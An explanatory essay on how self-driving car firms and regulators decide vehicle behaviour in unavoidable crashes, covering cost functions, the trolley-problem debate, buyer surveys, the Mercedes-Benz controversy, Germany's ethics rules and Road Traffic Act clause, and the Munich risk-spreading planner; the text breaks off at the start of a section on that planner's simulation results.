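# How self-driving car companies decide what their cars do in unavoidable crashes

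## Unavoidable crashes and the choices a firm has to make

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver's attention. The system never gets tired or drunk, and its sensors cover every direction at once, so it can prevent many, but not all, of the crashes that people cause. A crash is unavoidable when no action the car can take would prevent every collision, though its actions still affect whom it hits and how hard. Its maker's decisions long before the crash determine those actions, whether the maker wrote rules in code, chose training data, or did not address the question.

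Some crashes will be unavoidable however good a car's sensors are. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) borrowed from robotics the idea of an "inevitable collision state", in which every path open to a robot ends in a collision. Software can keep a robot out of such states while everything around it moves predictably, but people, animals and human drivers often don't. Goodall gives the example of a car boxed in by the queue at a red light as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete knowledge of the scene and instant reactions, the car could not get out of the way.

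Handing control back to a person doesn't solve the problem either, because human reactions are often too slow, as Nyholm (2018) points out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. He likens the belief that cars need no instructions for crashes to the belief that the Titanic needed no lifeboats. Goodall adds that a driver improvises a response, whereas the software runs logic that engineers settled months or years earlier. The software's response is therefore a design decision, and people can fairly ask a firm to account for it in a way that they can't ask a driver to account for a flinch.

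### A cyclist twelve metres ahead

For example, a car carrying one passenger is travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) along a two-way street. A cyclist enters the car's lane from the right, 12 m ahead. The system takes 0.3 s to detect the cyclist and apply the brakes. The car then slows by 8 m/s every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

During the delay the car covers 13 × 0.3 = 3.9 m, and 8.1 m remain for braking. Under steady braking the square of the speed falls by twice the deceleration times the distance, so at the cyclist:

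v² = 13² − (2 × 8 × 8.1) = 169 − 129.6 = 39.4, and v ≈ 6.3 m/s

The car hits the cyclist at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h), a little over a second after the cyclist appeared. This calculation assumes the cyclist is crossing the lane, not riding along it. Stopping fully would have taken about 14.5 m, 2.5 m more than the car had. Because a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, braking has removed more than three quarters of that energy by the time of impact.

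The car could instead steer left, but it would hit an oncoming car with a driver in it. If that car is also travelling at 13 m/s, the two approach each other at 26 m/s until one of them brakes. There is no room to steer right.

Waymo (2024) used more than 500 million miles of driving data from the dashcam firm Nexar to reconstruct collisions between human-driven vehicles and vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle's protection. The risks of moderate and serious injury differed between cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians. A forecast of harm therefore depends on how the software classifies the person ahead as well as on the speed of impact, and the software can misclassify them.

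### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving systems divide the work into three stages. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a probable type. Prediction estimates what those objects might do next. A cyclist might keep crossing, stop or turn back, and an oncoming driver might or might not brake. The planner then generates possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds, selects one, and repeats the process a fraction of a second later. An end-to-end system replaces these separately engineered stages with one trained network that turns sensor input into steering and speed.

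Nobody has to write anything labelled "ethics" for this machinery to favour one person over another. The preference can sit in a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a number for how bad it is, so that the planner can take the lowest. Goodall wrote down a primitive version:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of outcomes that one path might lead to, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The planner multiplies each severity by its probability and adds the results. Goodall judged the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because someone has to rate death, injury and vehicle damage on a single scale.

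The severity scores engineers assign can change what the car does, as an invented example shows. Suppose braking in lane brings a 90% chance of hitting a cyclist, with a severity of 20. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of 18. Swerving into the oncoming lane brings a 60% chance of a head-on crash, with a severity of 60, and a 20% chance of hitting the cyclist anyway at higher speed, with a severity of 50. Its expected harm is 36 + 10 = 46, so the car brakes. If an engineer instead decides that belts and airbags protect the people in both cars well enough to score the head-on crash at 10, the expected harm of swerving falls to 6 + 10 = 16, and the car swerves in the same situation.

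Ranked rules don't need a common scale. The firm puts its requirements in order, such as "do not hit a person" above "stay in lane", and the planner breaks a lower rule before a higher one. Problems arise from how the rules are worded and from conflicts within a single rule. Goodall observes that a literal ban on harming anyone would forbid sudden braking, because it can give the passenger whiplash. In the cyclist's case, a rule against hitting people forbids both options, so the planner needs some other basis for choosing between them.

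When a car's behaviour is learned, there may be no explicit number or rule behind it. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning trains one by trial and error, usually in simulation, with a score for good and bad outcomes. How the network responds to the cyclist depends on which recordings or rewards the engineers supplied and how close any of them came to this case.

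Finally, a firm can settle on a default, such as braking hard in lane, without comparing the options. This approach is stronger than it may seem. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports the philosopher Rebecca Davnall's argument that when people or vehicles are within the braking distance of a car in working order, braking very hard is always safer than swerving. But a default also distributes risk, and here it leaves the cyclist with nearly all of it.

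### Four accounts of what the car should do

Harm minimisation is the view that the car should take the action with the least expected total harm. It uses the cost function above and counts every injury, whoever suffers it. Under this view, the right action in the cyclist example depends on the estimates of harm, just as it depended on the invented scores.

Occupant priority puts the people inside the car first. A Mercedes-Benz manager expressed this view in a 2016 interview and later retracted it. In the example, occupant priority favours braking because the passenger risks little from hitting a cyclist at 23 km/h but a lot from a head-on crash.

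Under equal treatment, nobody's safety counts for more because of who they are or where they sit. This principle limits the weight each person's safety can get but doesn't specify how to combine those weights, so it needs a second principle. One candidate is the philosopher Derek Leben's algorithm, which compares each person's chance of survival under each action and selects the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. If the worst-off person is a cyclist with a 95% chance when the car brakes, and an oncoming driver with a 90% chance when it swerves, the car brakes. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) objects that software can't be sure how many people a collision involves, let alone each person's chance of survival.

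A duty of care is each road user's legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. Under this duty, the car must brake promptly and fully for the cyclist and keep out of the oncoming driver's lane. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, derives a similar rule from the distribution of moral and legal responsibilities: a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He argues that this rule holds even for someone who would divert the trolley in the standard philosophical puzzle.

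On the first set of scores, all four accounts have the car brake in lane, but they disagree when the facts change. If there were an empty lane and a wall on the left instead of the oncoming car, and hitting the wall would bruise the passenger but spare the cyclist, harm minimisation and Leben's rule would both favour the wall. Occupant priority would still favour hitting the cyclist. A duty of care gives no quick answer, because the firm owes care to both its passenger and the cyclist.

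### The quarrel over the trolley problem

The puzzle that Lawlor mentions has shaped most writing on this subject. In the case Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people would divert it. Far fewer would push a heavy man off a bridge to stop it, though this would also kill one person to save five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is to explain that difference. Once cars began to drive themselves, writers replaced the trolley with a car and asked whom it should kill.

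Goodall's 2014 scenario was more careful than most. A bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which would cause a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course but causes a severe one if it doesn't. The software has to choose using only estimates of the odds.

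In 2016, Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids doubted the comparison with trolley cases. These cases include only a few facts, and readers are meant to ignore moral and legal responsibility, which nobody can do after a real collision. Their outcomes are also certain, while a firm that programs cars in advance has to work with risks. Nyholm adds, drawing on Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, that the people on the tracks are equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness has often created the danger, and it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk. If the cyclist ran a red light, this would count in the oncoming driver's favour.

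Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, questioned whether trolley cases can arise at all, since they require a crash that is certain and a car that is still under control. At low speed there may be time to choose, but the harms are unequal because a pedestrian might die where a passenger would only be injured. At high speed everyone might die, but the car has little control left. He presents this as a worry that depends on engineering facts, not as a proof.

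The cyclist example partly supports his view. The car has a choice, but swerving is a much worse option than the usual drawing with two arrows suggests. When the 0.3 s delay ends, the car is 8.1 m away, a distance it covers in 0.62 s at 13 m/s. If the tyres use all their grip to turn, at the same 8 m/s², the car moves sideways by at most ½ × 8 × 0.62² ≈ 1.5 m, less than its own width. That might clear a cyclist who has only just entered the lane. The car would hit a cyclist in the middle of the lane at almost full speed, because the tyres would have no grip left for braking.

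Keeling argues that these objections don't undermine the real use of trolley cases, which is to isolate features that matter morally. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps to explain how real gases behave even though no gas obeys it exactly. In one case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist to deflect the skid, killing one person to save many. Most people, he supposes, would not think the car obliged to kill. If that is right, total harm cannot be the only thing that counts, and the design should somehow reflect the difference between doing harm and allowing it. He thinks this holds even when outcomes are uncertain, because a planner that maximises expected value still needs an account of what is valuable, which probabilities can't provide.

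Keeling concedes that it is a mistake to program trolley cases into a car as instructions for crashes, because the software lacks the information such instructions assume and because trained networks don't follow explicit rules of that sort. The cases can still inform the people who design a system. This conclusion seems right, since someone has to put a value on s(x) and the trolley literature is one of the few bodies of work on what that value should include, but it doesn't help with the 0.62 seconds.

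Himmelreich's positive proposal has held up better than the dispute. He asks what the car was doing before the cyclist appeared. With the same delay and the same brakes, a car travelling at 12 m/s instead of 13 has an impact speed of 3.1 m/s, half what it would have been. At 11.6 m/s, the car stops about ten centimetres short. Driving at 11.6 m/s instead of 13 adds roughly nine seconds to every kilometre of such street, for the passenger and everyone behind. Lane position involves a similar trade-off, since giving a cyclist on the right more room brings the car closer to the traffic on the left.

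One driver's habits make little difference overall, but a fleet's matter because every car that runs the software behaves the same way at every crossing. "Algorithms become policy," Himmelreich wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the choice, because people yield unevenly. He cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars drove past waiting black pedestrians as past white ones. He also describes a financial incentive. American courts tie damages partly to the victim's lost income, so a firm that wanted to hold its liability steady would have a reason to have its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. He does not report that any firm has done this.

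### What buyers say they want

A firm also has to sell cars or rides. The best-known evidence on that comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. They ran six online surveys of people in the United States between June and November 2015, recruiting participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for 25 cents each.

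In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The median answer to how firms should program cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Approval of sacrificing the passenger averaged 23% when it would save only one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

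In the third survey (259 people), participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member or another companion. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral, though less strongly. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey (267 people), participants divided 100 points between types of algorithm. The algorithm that sacrificed passengers got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

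Participants in the fifth survey (376 people) were more willing to have the law require self-sacrifice of software than of human drivers, but average agreement with such laws stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule might increase deaths overall if it discouraged people from using a technology that was safer in other ways.

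It is unclear how far a firm should trust the commercial lesson of these surveys, which is to praise harm minimisation but sell cars that put their occupants first. The surveys recorded intentions about a product that almost nobody had used, and their scenarios made every death certain. Their questions were also about owning a car, and someone who hails a robotaxi for ten minutes may not think as an owner does. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warned that the purchase gap reflected opinion at the very start of public debate and might not last. Nyholm adds that participants gave no reasons for their answers, and that nobody could defend, as a general rule, wanting only other people's cars to sacrifice their occupants.

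A firm could let each owner decide. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that the user sets, and Jason Millar argued that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral views. The surveys suggest that most owners would choose to protect themselves. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that it is in people's own interest for all cars to have the same setting, because everyone's chances of surviving improve when cars coordinate how they crash. The philosopher Patrick Lin called individual settings a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose them on racist grounds.

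### What firms have put in writing

*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) examines what companies say on the subject. The researchers began with the 66 firms that held a California permit to test self-driving cars in June 2020, asked them for technical and business reports from the previous five years, and searched their websites. This produced 86 documents from 29 firms, including Waymo, Tesla, Ford and GM Cruise. The researchers looked for 21 ethical issues in the documents, then checked their reading with a keyword search.

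None of the firms' documents discussed a trolley case, a situation in which the car must make a hard moral choice between people. By contrast, more than half of the 238 scholarly articles that the same team reviewed mentioned the trolley problem. Toyota and Nuro both wrote that some crashes would happen, but the firms treated them as "edge cases", rare events for simulation and testing, and wrote about radar and about slowing down where something blocks the view. No firm's documents addressed fairness or discrimination.

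Martinho and colleagues read this as a strategy to minimise liability risk, and they describe a legal argument that would explain it. A firm that programs a car to swerve towards the smaller group may face punitive damages for targeting those people, whereas it would owe only compensation if the car kept its course, even if more people died. They caution that this argument simplifies the law. Still, it is one reason a default like braking in lane might appeal to a firm's lawyers as much as to its engineers.

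The finding draws on documents from only 29 of the 66 permit holders. The team counted only documents that it could save as PDF files, which excluded blog posts. It also notes that firms write such reports for investors, customers and regulators. The absence of a topic from these reports is therefore weak evidence about a car's cost function.

Nuro came closest to an exception. At the time, the company made a small delivery vehicle, which it described to the US road-safety regulator as a platform without driver or passengers. In *Delivering Safety* (2018), as Martinho and colleagues quote it, Nuro wrote that in an unavoidable collision such a vehicle could put "the safety of humans, other road users, and occupied vehicles" ahead of its contents. This is easy to promise for a vehicle that carries only goods, such as groceries. It would let the vehicle drive into a wall to avoid hitting a cyclist.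 But it doesn't rank the cyclist against the driver of an oncoming car, since it protects both. It also doesn't cover the vehicle's own passengers, and by 2024 Nuro was moving into robotaxis and privately owned cars, which carry people.

Nobody seems to have repeated the California count since. In the nearest later work, *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The researchers showed them a car coming up behind a slower cyclist on a road where solid double lines forbid crossing. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will reach an important meeting on time only if the car keeps its speed. The specialists consistently put safety first and thought the car might break the traffic rule in the right circumstances. Their answers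 are recommendations and don't describe what any firm's planner does.

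## Mercedes-Benz and the German law against ranking people

In autumn 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, said in an interview at the Paris motor show that a self-driving car should save the person inside it. Companies avoid this question in their documents, and Mercedes-Benz disowned his remark within about two weeks. By then the German government had appointed a commission to write rules for unavoidable crashes. Since 2021 German law has forbidden a car's software to weigh people by characteristics such as age or sex, but it leaves much of the choice to the manufacturer.

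### "Save the one in the car"

The interview first appeared on an Australian motoring site on 5 October 2016. Taylor (2016) reports in *Save the driver, says Benz* that von Hugo said that if a car can certainly save somebody, it should: "Save the one in the car." He said the car could sacrifice itself for people outside, but "you don't know what happens to them after that", because these situations are often very complex.

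Von Hugo's argument was about certainty and control, and he did not claim that passengers' lives are worth more. A carmaker knows where its passengers sit and how the car's body crumples at a given speed. It knows much less about what will happen to a pedestrian the car has just swerved to miss, who might be run over by the next vehicle. In terms of Goodall's cost function, von Hugo's argument concerned the probabilities, not the severities.

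On that reading, the argument supports less than he wanted. Suppose a car can either save its one passenger for certain or give each of two pedestrians a 70% chance of survival, and whoever it doesn't protect will die. Protecting the pedestrians saves 1.4 lives on average, against 1 for the passenger, so certainty alone isn't enough reason to choose the passenger. The firm's knowledge of its own product can also be a reason to protect people outside the car. Engineers who have crash-tested a car can be fairly confident that a belted passenger will survive a slow collision with a wall without serious injury, and that is when the car can spare a cyclist with the least risk to its passenger.

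Von Hugo thought the question would matter less and less. He told Taylor that 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

The story spread because carmakers had avoided the subject until then, as Taylor himself said when WGBH's *Carmakers Question the Future of the Automobile, the Driver and the Industry* (2016) covered his report. Taylor also wrote for the American magazine Car and Driver, which ran its version on 7 October, according to Motor Authority. Headlines soon went further than the interview. Brown's article was titled *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers*, and the cycling site road.cc added cyclists to the people a Mercedes would sacrifice. Von Hugo's published quotations mention neither pedestrians nor cyclists. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, saw a commercial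 advantage in putting passengers first, since surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues had just suggested that buyers want a car that protects them.

Daimler, the parent company, then issued a statement, which Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed in full. The company wrote that neither programmers nor automated systems may "weigh the value of human lives". It said that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, and that German law would not allow it to choose one person over another. It also said that its engineers were working to avoid dilemmas through a "risk-avoiding operating strategy". Daimler called for an international debate and promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable.

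Daimler also claimed that the press had misquoted its manager, and Mercedes told Jalopnik that some of his words were missing. This is hard to check because no transcript seems to have appeared. Taylor's Australian article contains more of the interview than the Car and Driver passage that Jalopnik reprinted, but the additional words give von Hugo's reason and don't soften his conclusion. The British magazine Auto Express ran almost identical quotations in *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians*, but this is weak corroboration because Taylor was responsible for at least two of the three versions. When Jalopnik contacted Car and Driver, the magazine had not heard from Mercedes about any error.

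Jalopnik thought the company could not win. A luxury brand would sound monstrous if it protected the people in its cars at the expense of pedestrians, but if it did the opposite, it would be telling customers that their car might kill them.

### Whether a car can refuse to weigh lives

Suppose an engineer takes Daimler's statement literally and has to program the car that meets the cyclist. Braking in lane leaves the cyclist with nearly all the risk, while swerving moves much of it to the oncoming driver and the passenger. The engineer can't avoid the choice by having the software do nothing, because the car would then continue at 13 m/s, which is the worst outcome for the cyclist.

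The engineer might read the statement narrowly, as a ban on scoring one person's death as worse than another's. A cost function that gives everyone the same severity for the same injury would comply. But it would still compare outcomes. With the invented scores from the earlier example, the car would brake or swerve depending on how someone had rated a head-on crash.

The engineer might instead read the law broadly, as a ban on comparing harms to different people at all. The car then needs a default, such as braking fully in its lane. That may well be the right default, but the case for it depends on who is likely to get hurt if cars swerve instead, so the firm has made the comparison in advance. Daimler's promise of the highest possible safety for all road users has the same weakness, since it doesn't cover cases where protecting one person endangers another.

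The risk-avoiding strategy is more useful to an engineer. Like Himmelreich's slower approach speed, it can spare the cyclist without anyone having to rank people. The firm still has to weigh delay against risk, but that decision is easier to defend because the firm makes it before anyone is in danger.

### The Ethics Commission's rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held its first meeting on 30 September 2016, five days before Taylor's article appeared. The German transport minister appointed its fourteen members, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. They included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and the president of the national motoring club. Members from the car industry included Renata Jungo Brüngger, Daimler's board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Volkswagen's head of research and development. The commission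 published twenty rules in June 2017.

Several of the rules resemble Daimler's statement. Rule 5 asks designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, or limits on where the cars may operate. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property when a crash is unavoidable. The members recognized that damage to property can hurt people later, for instance if a tanker spills its oil or a city loses its power supply. They adopted the rule anyway because they thought it was technically feasible and would do the most good in most cases.

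Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The Ethics Commission wrote that such choices depend on the particular situation and that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It gave the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver can choose to go over the cliff to avoid them. If the software makes that choice, a programmer has decided that the driver will die, and the Commission thought that even a correct decision of this kind would take away the driver's right to decide for himself. It added that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully under German law but isn't necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and an engineer can't turn it into a general instruction beforehand.

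Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The prohibition on offsetting and the permission to reduce numbers look contradictory. The prohibition draws on a 2006 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, in a case about hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The Commission defended the permission by arguing that a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. Before any crash, a policy of hurting as few people as possible may lower the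 risk for everyone, including those it later harms. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in each person's interest beforehand even though it will injure a few.

The comparison justifies the policy only if the policy reduces every road user's risk equally, as the Commission required. That condition is hard to meet, and a policy can fail it even while reducing total deaths. Suppose a city has 800,000 car occupants and 200,000 cyclists, and unavoidable crashes kill eight occupants and two cyclists a year. Everyone's risk is 10 in a million. New software that always steers towards the smaller group cuts the total to eight deaths, but because cyclists usually ride alone, four of the dead are now cyclists. An occupant's risk has halved to 5 in a million, while a cyclist's has doubled to 20 in a million.

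Some members of the Commission thought it reasonable for the car to save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them it can save. The Commission reached no consensus on this and recommended further study.

Rule 9 bars the software from taking into account whether the cyclist ahead is a child or the oncoming driver is eighty, but it doesn't settle which of them the car should protect. The clause about uninvolved people clearly protects a pedestrian on the pavement, so the car may not mount the pavement to save its passenger. The Commission did not say whether a cyclist on the road, who adds little to the danger of traffic, counts as uninvolved.

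The rules give more guidance if there is a wall on the left instead of an oncoming car. The Commission preferred property damage to injury, and injury to death, which favours hitting the wall when that would bruise the passenger and save the cyclist's life. But the Commission also refused to impose a duty on a car's user to sacrifice his own life for others. The passenger's obligation to accept harm therefore ends somewhere between a bruise and death, and the engineer has to decide where.

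Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, objects that the Commission never settled on a consistent explanation of Rule 9 and that it drew on the wrong tradition. The Commission traced the trolley problem to a 1951 case by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel asked whether a court should find the official culpable. The question for self-driving cars is what society should instruct thousands of vehicles to do in advance, and someone could excuse Welzel's official without wanting to program his decision into a car. This seems a fair criticism of the Commission's history, but it is less damaging to Rule 8, which makes much the same distinction between judging a decision afterwards and programming it beforehand.

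### What the public chose online

While the Commission was meeting, a research team was collecting answers from the public on a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, with different characters dying in each case. The characters included people and pets, and the scenarios varied their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were inside the car or crossing the road, and whether they were crossing legally. Because each visitor judged a series of randomly generated scenarios, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

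Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. More than two million participants had made about 40 million decisions. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

The first of these preferences agrees with Rule 7. The preference for saving more people goes beyond Rule 9, which permits programming that reduces injuries in general but prohibits trading victims against each other. Kirchmair points out that the preference for the young directly contradicts Rule 9. A government that treated the Moral Machine results as a vote would have to require programming that the Commission prohibited.

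There are good reasons not to treat it as a vote. The visitors had to choose one group or the other. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that when people can also choose to treat everyone equally, most of them do, at least where the difference is one of age, sex or status. Kirchmair thinks this criticism doesn't undermine the preference for saving the larger group. His own worry is that the philosophers who invented the trolley cases were puzzled because saving more people isn't always right, and a survey that varies who dies but largely ignores how the harm comes about will miss this. He still thinks it would be wrong to ignore a clear tendency among ordinary people when a study has measured it well.

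Engineers also face a practical problem. The website labelled some of its characters as doctors or homeless people and told visitors for certain who would die, but a car can't get either kind of information from its cameras.

### The clause in the Road Traffic Act

On 23 August 2017, the federal government adopted a plan to implement the Commission's rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In July 2021, the Autonomous Driving Act added new sections to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident avoidance system. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the manufacturer must design this system to avoid and reduce damage. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If harm to human life is also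 unavoidable, it must not apply any further weighting based on personal characteristics, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

A manufacturer therefore has to build such a system and declare that the vehicle meets the conditions. Very different planners would satisfy the wording, including one that minimises total expected injury, provided its severity scores ignore who the people are, and one that always brakes in lane. Parliament left out the Commission's prohibition on offsetting victims and its protection for uninvolved people, so the clause covers less than Rule 9.

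The law also doesn't obviously exclude what von Hugo proposed. Sitting inside the car is not the same kind of personal characteristic as age or sex. A car that always favoured its occupants would treat young and old passengers alike, and all pedestrians alike. The law's listed examples don't settle whether this would be allowed, and a court might find other grounds against it.

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426. As adopted by the European Commission in 2022, the regulation contained a ban similar to Germany's on weighting people by personal characteristics. It also required that protecting people outside the vehicle not come second to protecting people inside, which makes it unlawful to prioritize occupants as a general policy. However, the regulation doesn't establish the opposite priority, and it contains no formula for choosing between two people outside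 the vehicle, such as a cyclist and the driver of an oncoming car.

Under the German ban on using personal characteristics, a planner has to ignore age even if the car's sensors supply it. Older people are more fragile, so a model that used age would predict injuries more accurately, and a planner that minimised harm with that model would steer away from them. Accepting somewhat worse forecasts to avoid sorting people is defensible, but it means the car won't always minimise harm.

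Kirchmair concludes that the Act does too little to regulate dilemmas to serve as a model for Europe or the United States. He thinks states' duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives harm minimisation a prominent role, perhaps even where it means offsetting lives against each other. He also argues that lawmakers should make this decision, not private companies or individual owners. Where the clause gives no rule, the manufacturer's engineers decide. One can agree that lawmakers should decide and still reject his preference for minimising harm, as the Commission did.

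Mercedes-Benz later sold a car that drives itself in limited conditions. In December 2021, the German authorities gave its S-Class one of the first international approvals for conditional automation, in which a person must be ready to take over. Section 1e covers vehicles that need no driver, so it doesn't apply to this system.

### A planner that spreads risk

Path-planning software from the Technical University of Munich shows how an engineer might apply principles like these. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the software, which was designed to follow the twenty recommendations that an expert group made to the European Commission in 2020. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user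 nearby. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, then chooses the path in the highest available level with the lowest value on its cost function. It repeats this at each time step.

A path is fully valid only if its risk stays below a maximum acceptable level. The software therefore won't overtake a cyclist when the risk is too high and it could stay behind instead. A maximum of zero wouldn't work, because a car that accepts no risk can't move. Among valid paths, the software also considers comfort and progress towards the destination. When no valid path is left, as in an unavoidable crash, it considers only risk.

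Risk is again probability multiplied by harm, as in Goodall's cost function. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm depends first on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

The two parties A and B have masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 90 kg cross a car's path at 4 m/s, and the 1,500 kg car brakes but still hits them at 6.3 m/s. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 7 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. If two such cars crash head-on at 13 m/s each, the velocity of both changes by 13 m/s.

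A second formula converts this change into a harm score H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The score is the probability of a serious injury. The constants c₀ and c₁ and the term for the part of the vehicle that is hit come from a statistical fit to American crash records. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside a vehicle and for unprotected people, such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage. The formula also has no term for the number of people in a vehicle, so a full car gets the same score as one with only a driver.

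The planner then combines the risks R of the different road users:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users, so reducing it reduces the total. J_E measures inequality as the average difference in risk between any two of them. J_M is the worst harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. J_R reduces the weight of people responsible for the danger. The w's set how much each principle counts.

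The cyclist example shows how these terms conflict. The table multiplies each of the earlier probabilities by a harm score, and both sets of numbers are invented. All the weights and γ are 1.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve left |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
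| Inequality (J_E) | 0.18 | 0 |
| Worst harm (J_M) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Total cost | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The car brakes. But the inequality term favours swerving, partly for the bad reason that swerving makes everyone's risk equal by endangering two people who were safe. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In the Munich planner the other terms outweigh the inequality term, but only if the weights are right. If the exponent γ is 4 instead of 1 and the road situation is the same, the worst-harm term shrinks to 0.01 for braking and 0.13 for swerving, the totals become 0.28 and 0.25, and the car swerves into the oncoming lane.

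The responsibility term could reverse the result again. The software calculates the area that each road user could reach while obeying the traffic rules, and treats a collision outside that area as that person's responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility because their vehicles are dangerous, and a driver who runs into the car in front bears more. If the cyclist ran a red light and the software put the cyclist's responsibility at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to just under 1, the totals would be about 0.21 for braking and 0.22 for swerving, so the car would brake.

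That calculation averages the responsibility term over the three road users, as the planner does for total risk. The 2022 paper gives the term as a plain sum, which, taken literally, would count danger to the cyclist as a benefit in this case. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner must never do that.

One purpose of this term is to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that responsibility can be much harder to judge than a traffic rule suggests, since someone who runs into the road may be fleeing for their life. Children are an even harder case under German law. Most people would excuse a child who cycles through a red light, but software that assigned the child less responsibility because of age would arguably be weighting people by a personal characteristic.

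### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded on real roads and some made dangerous by hand. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. They weighted all the principles equally except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

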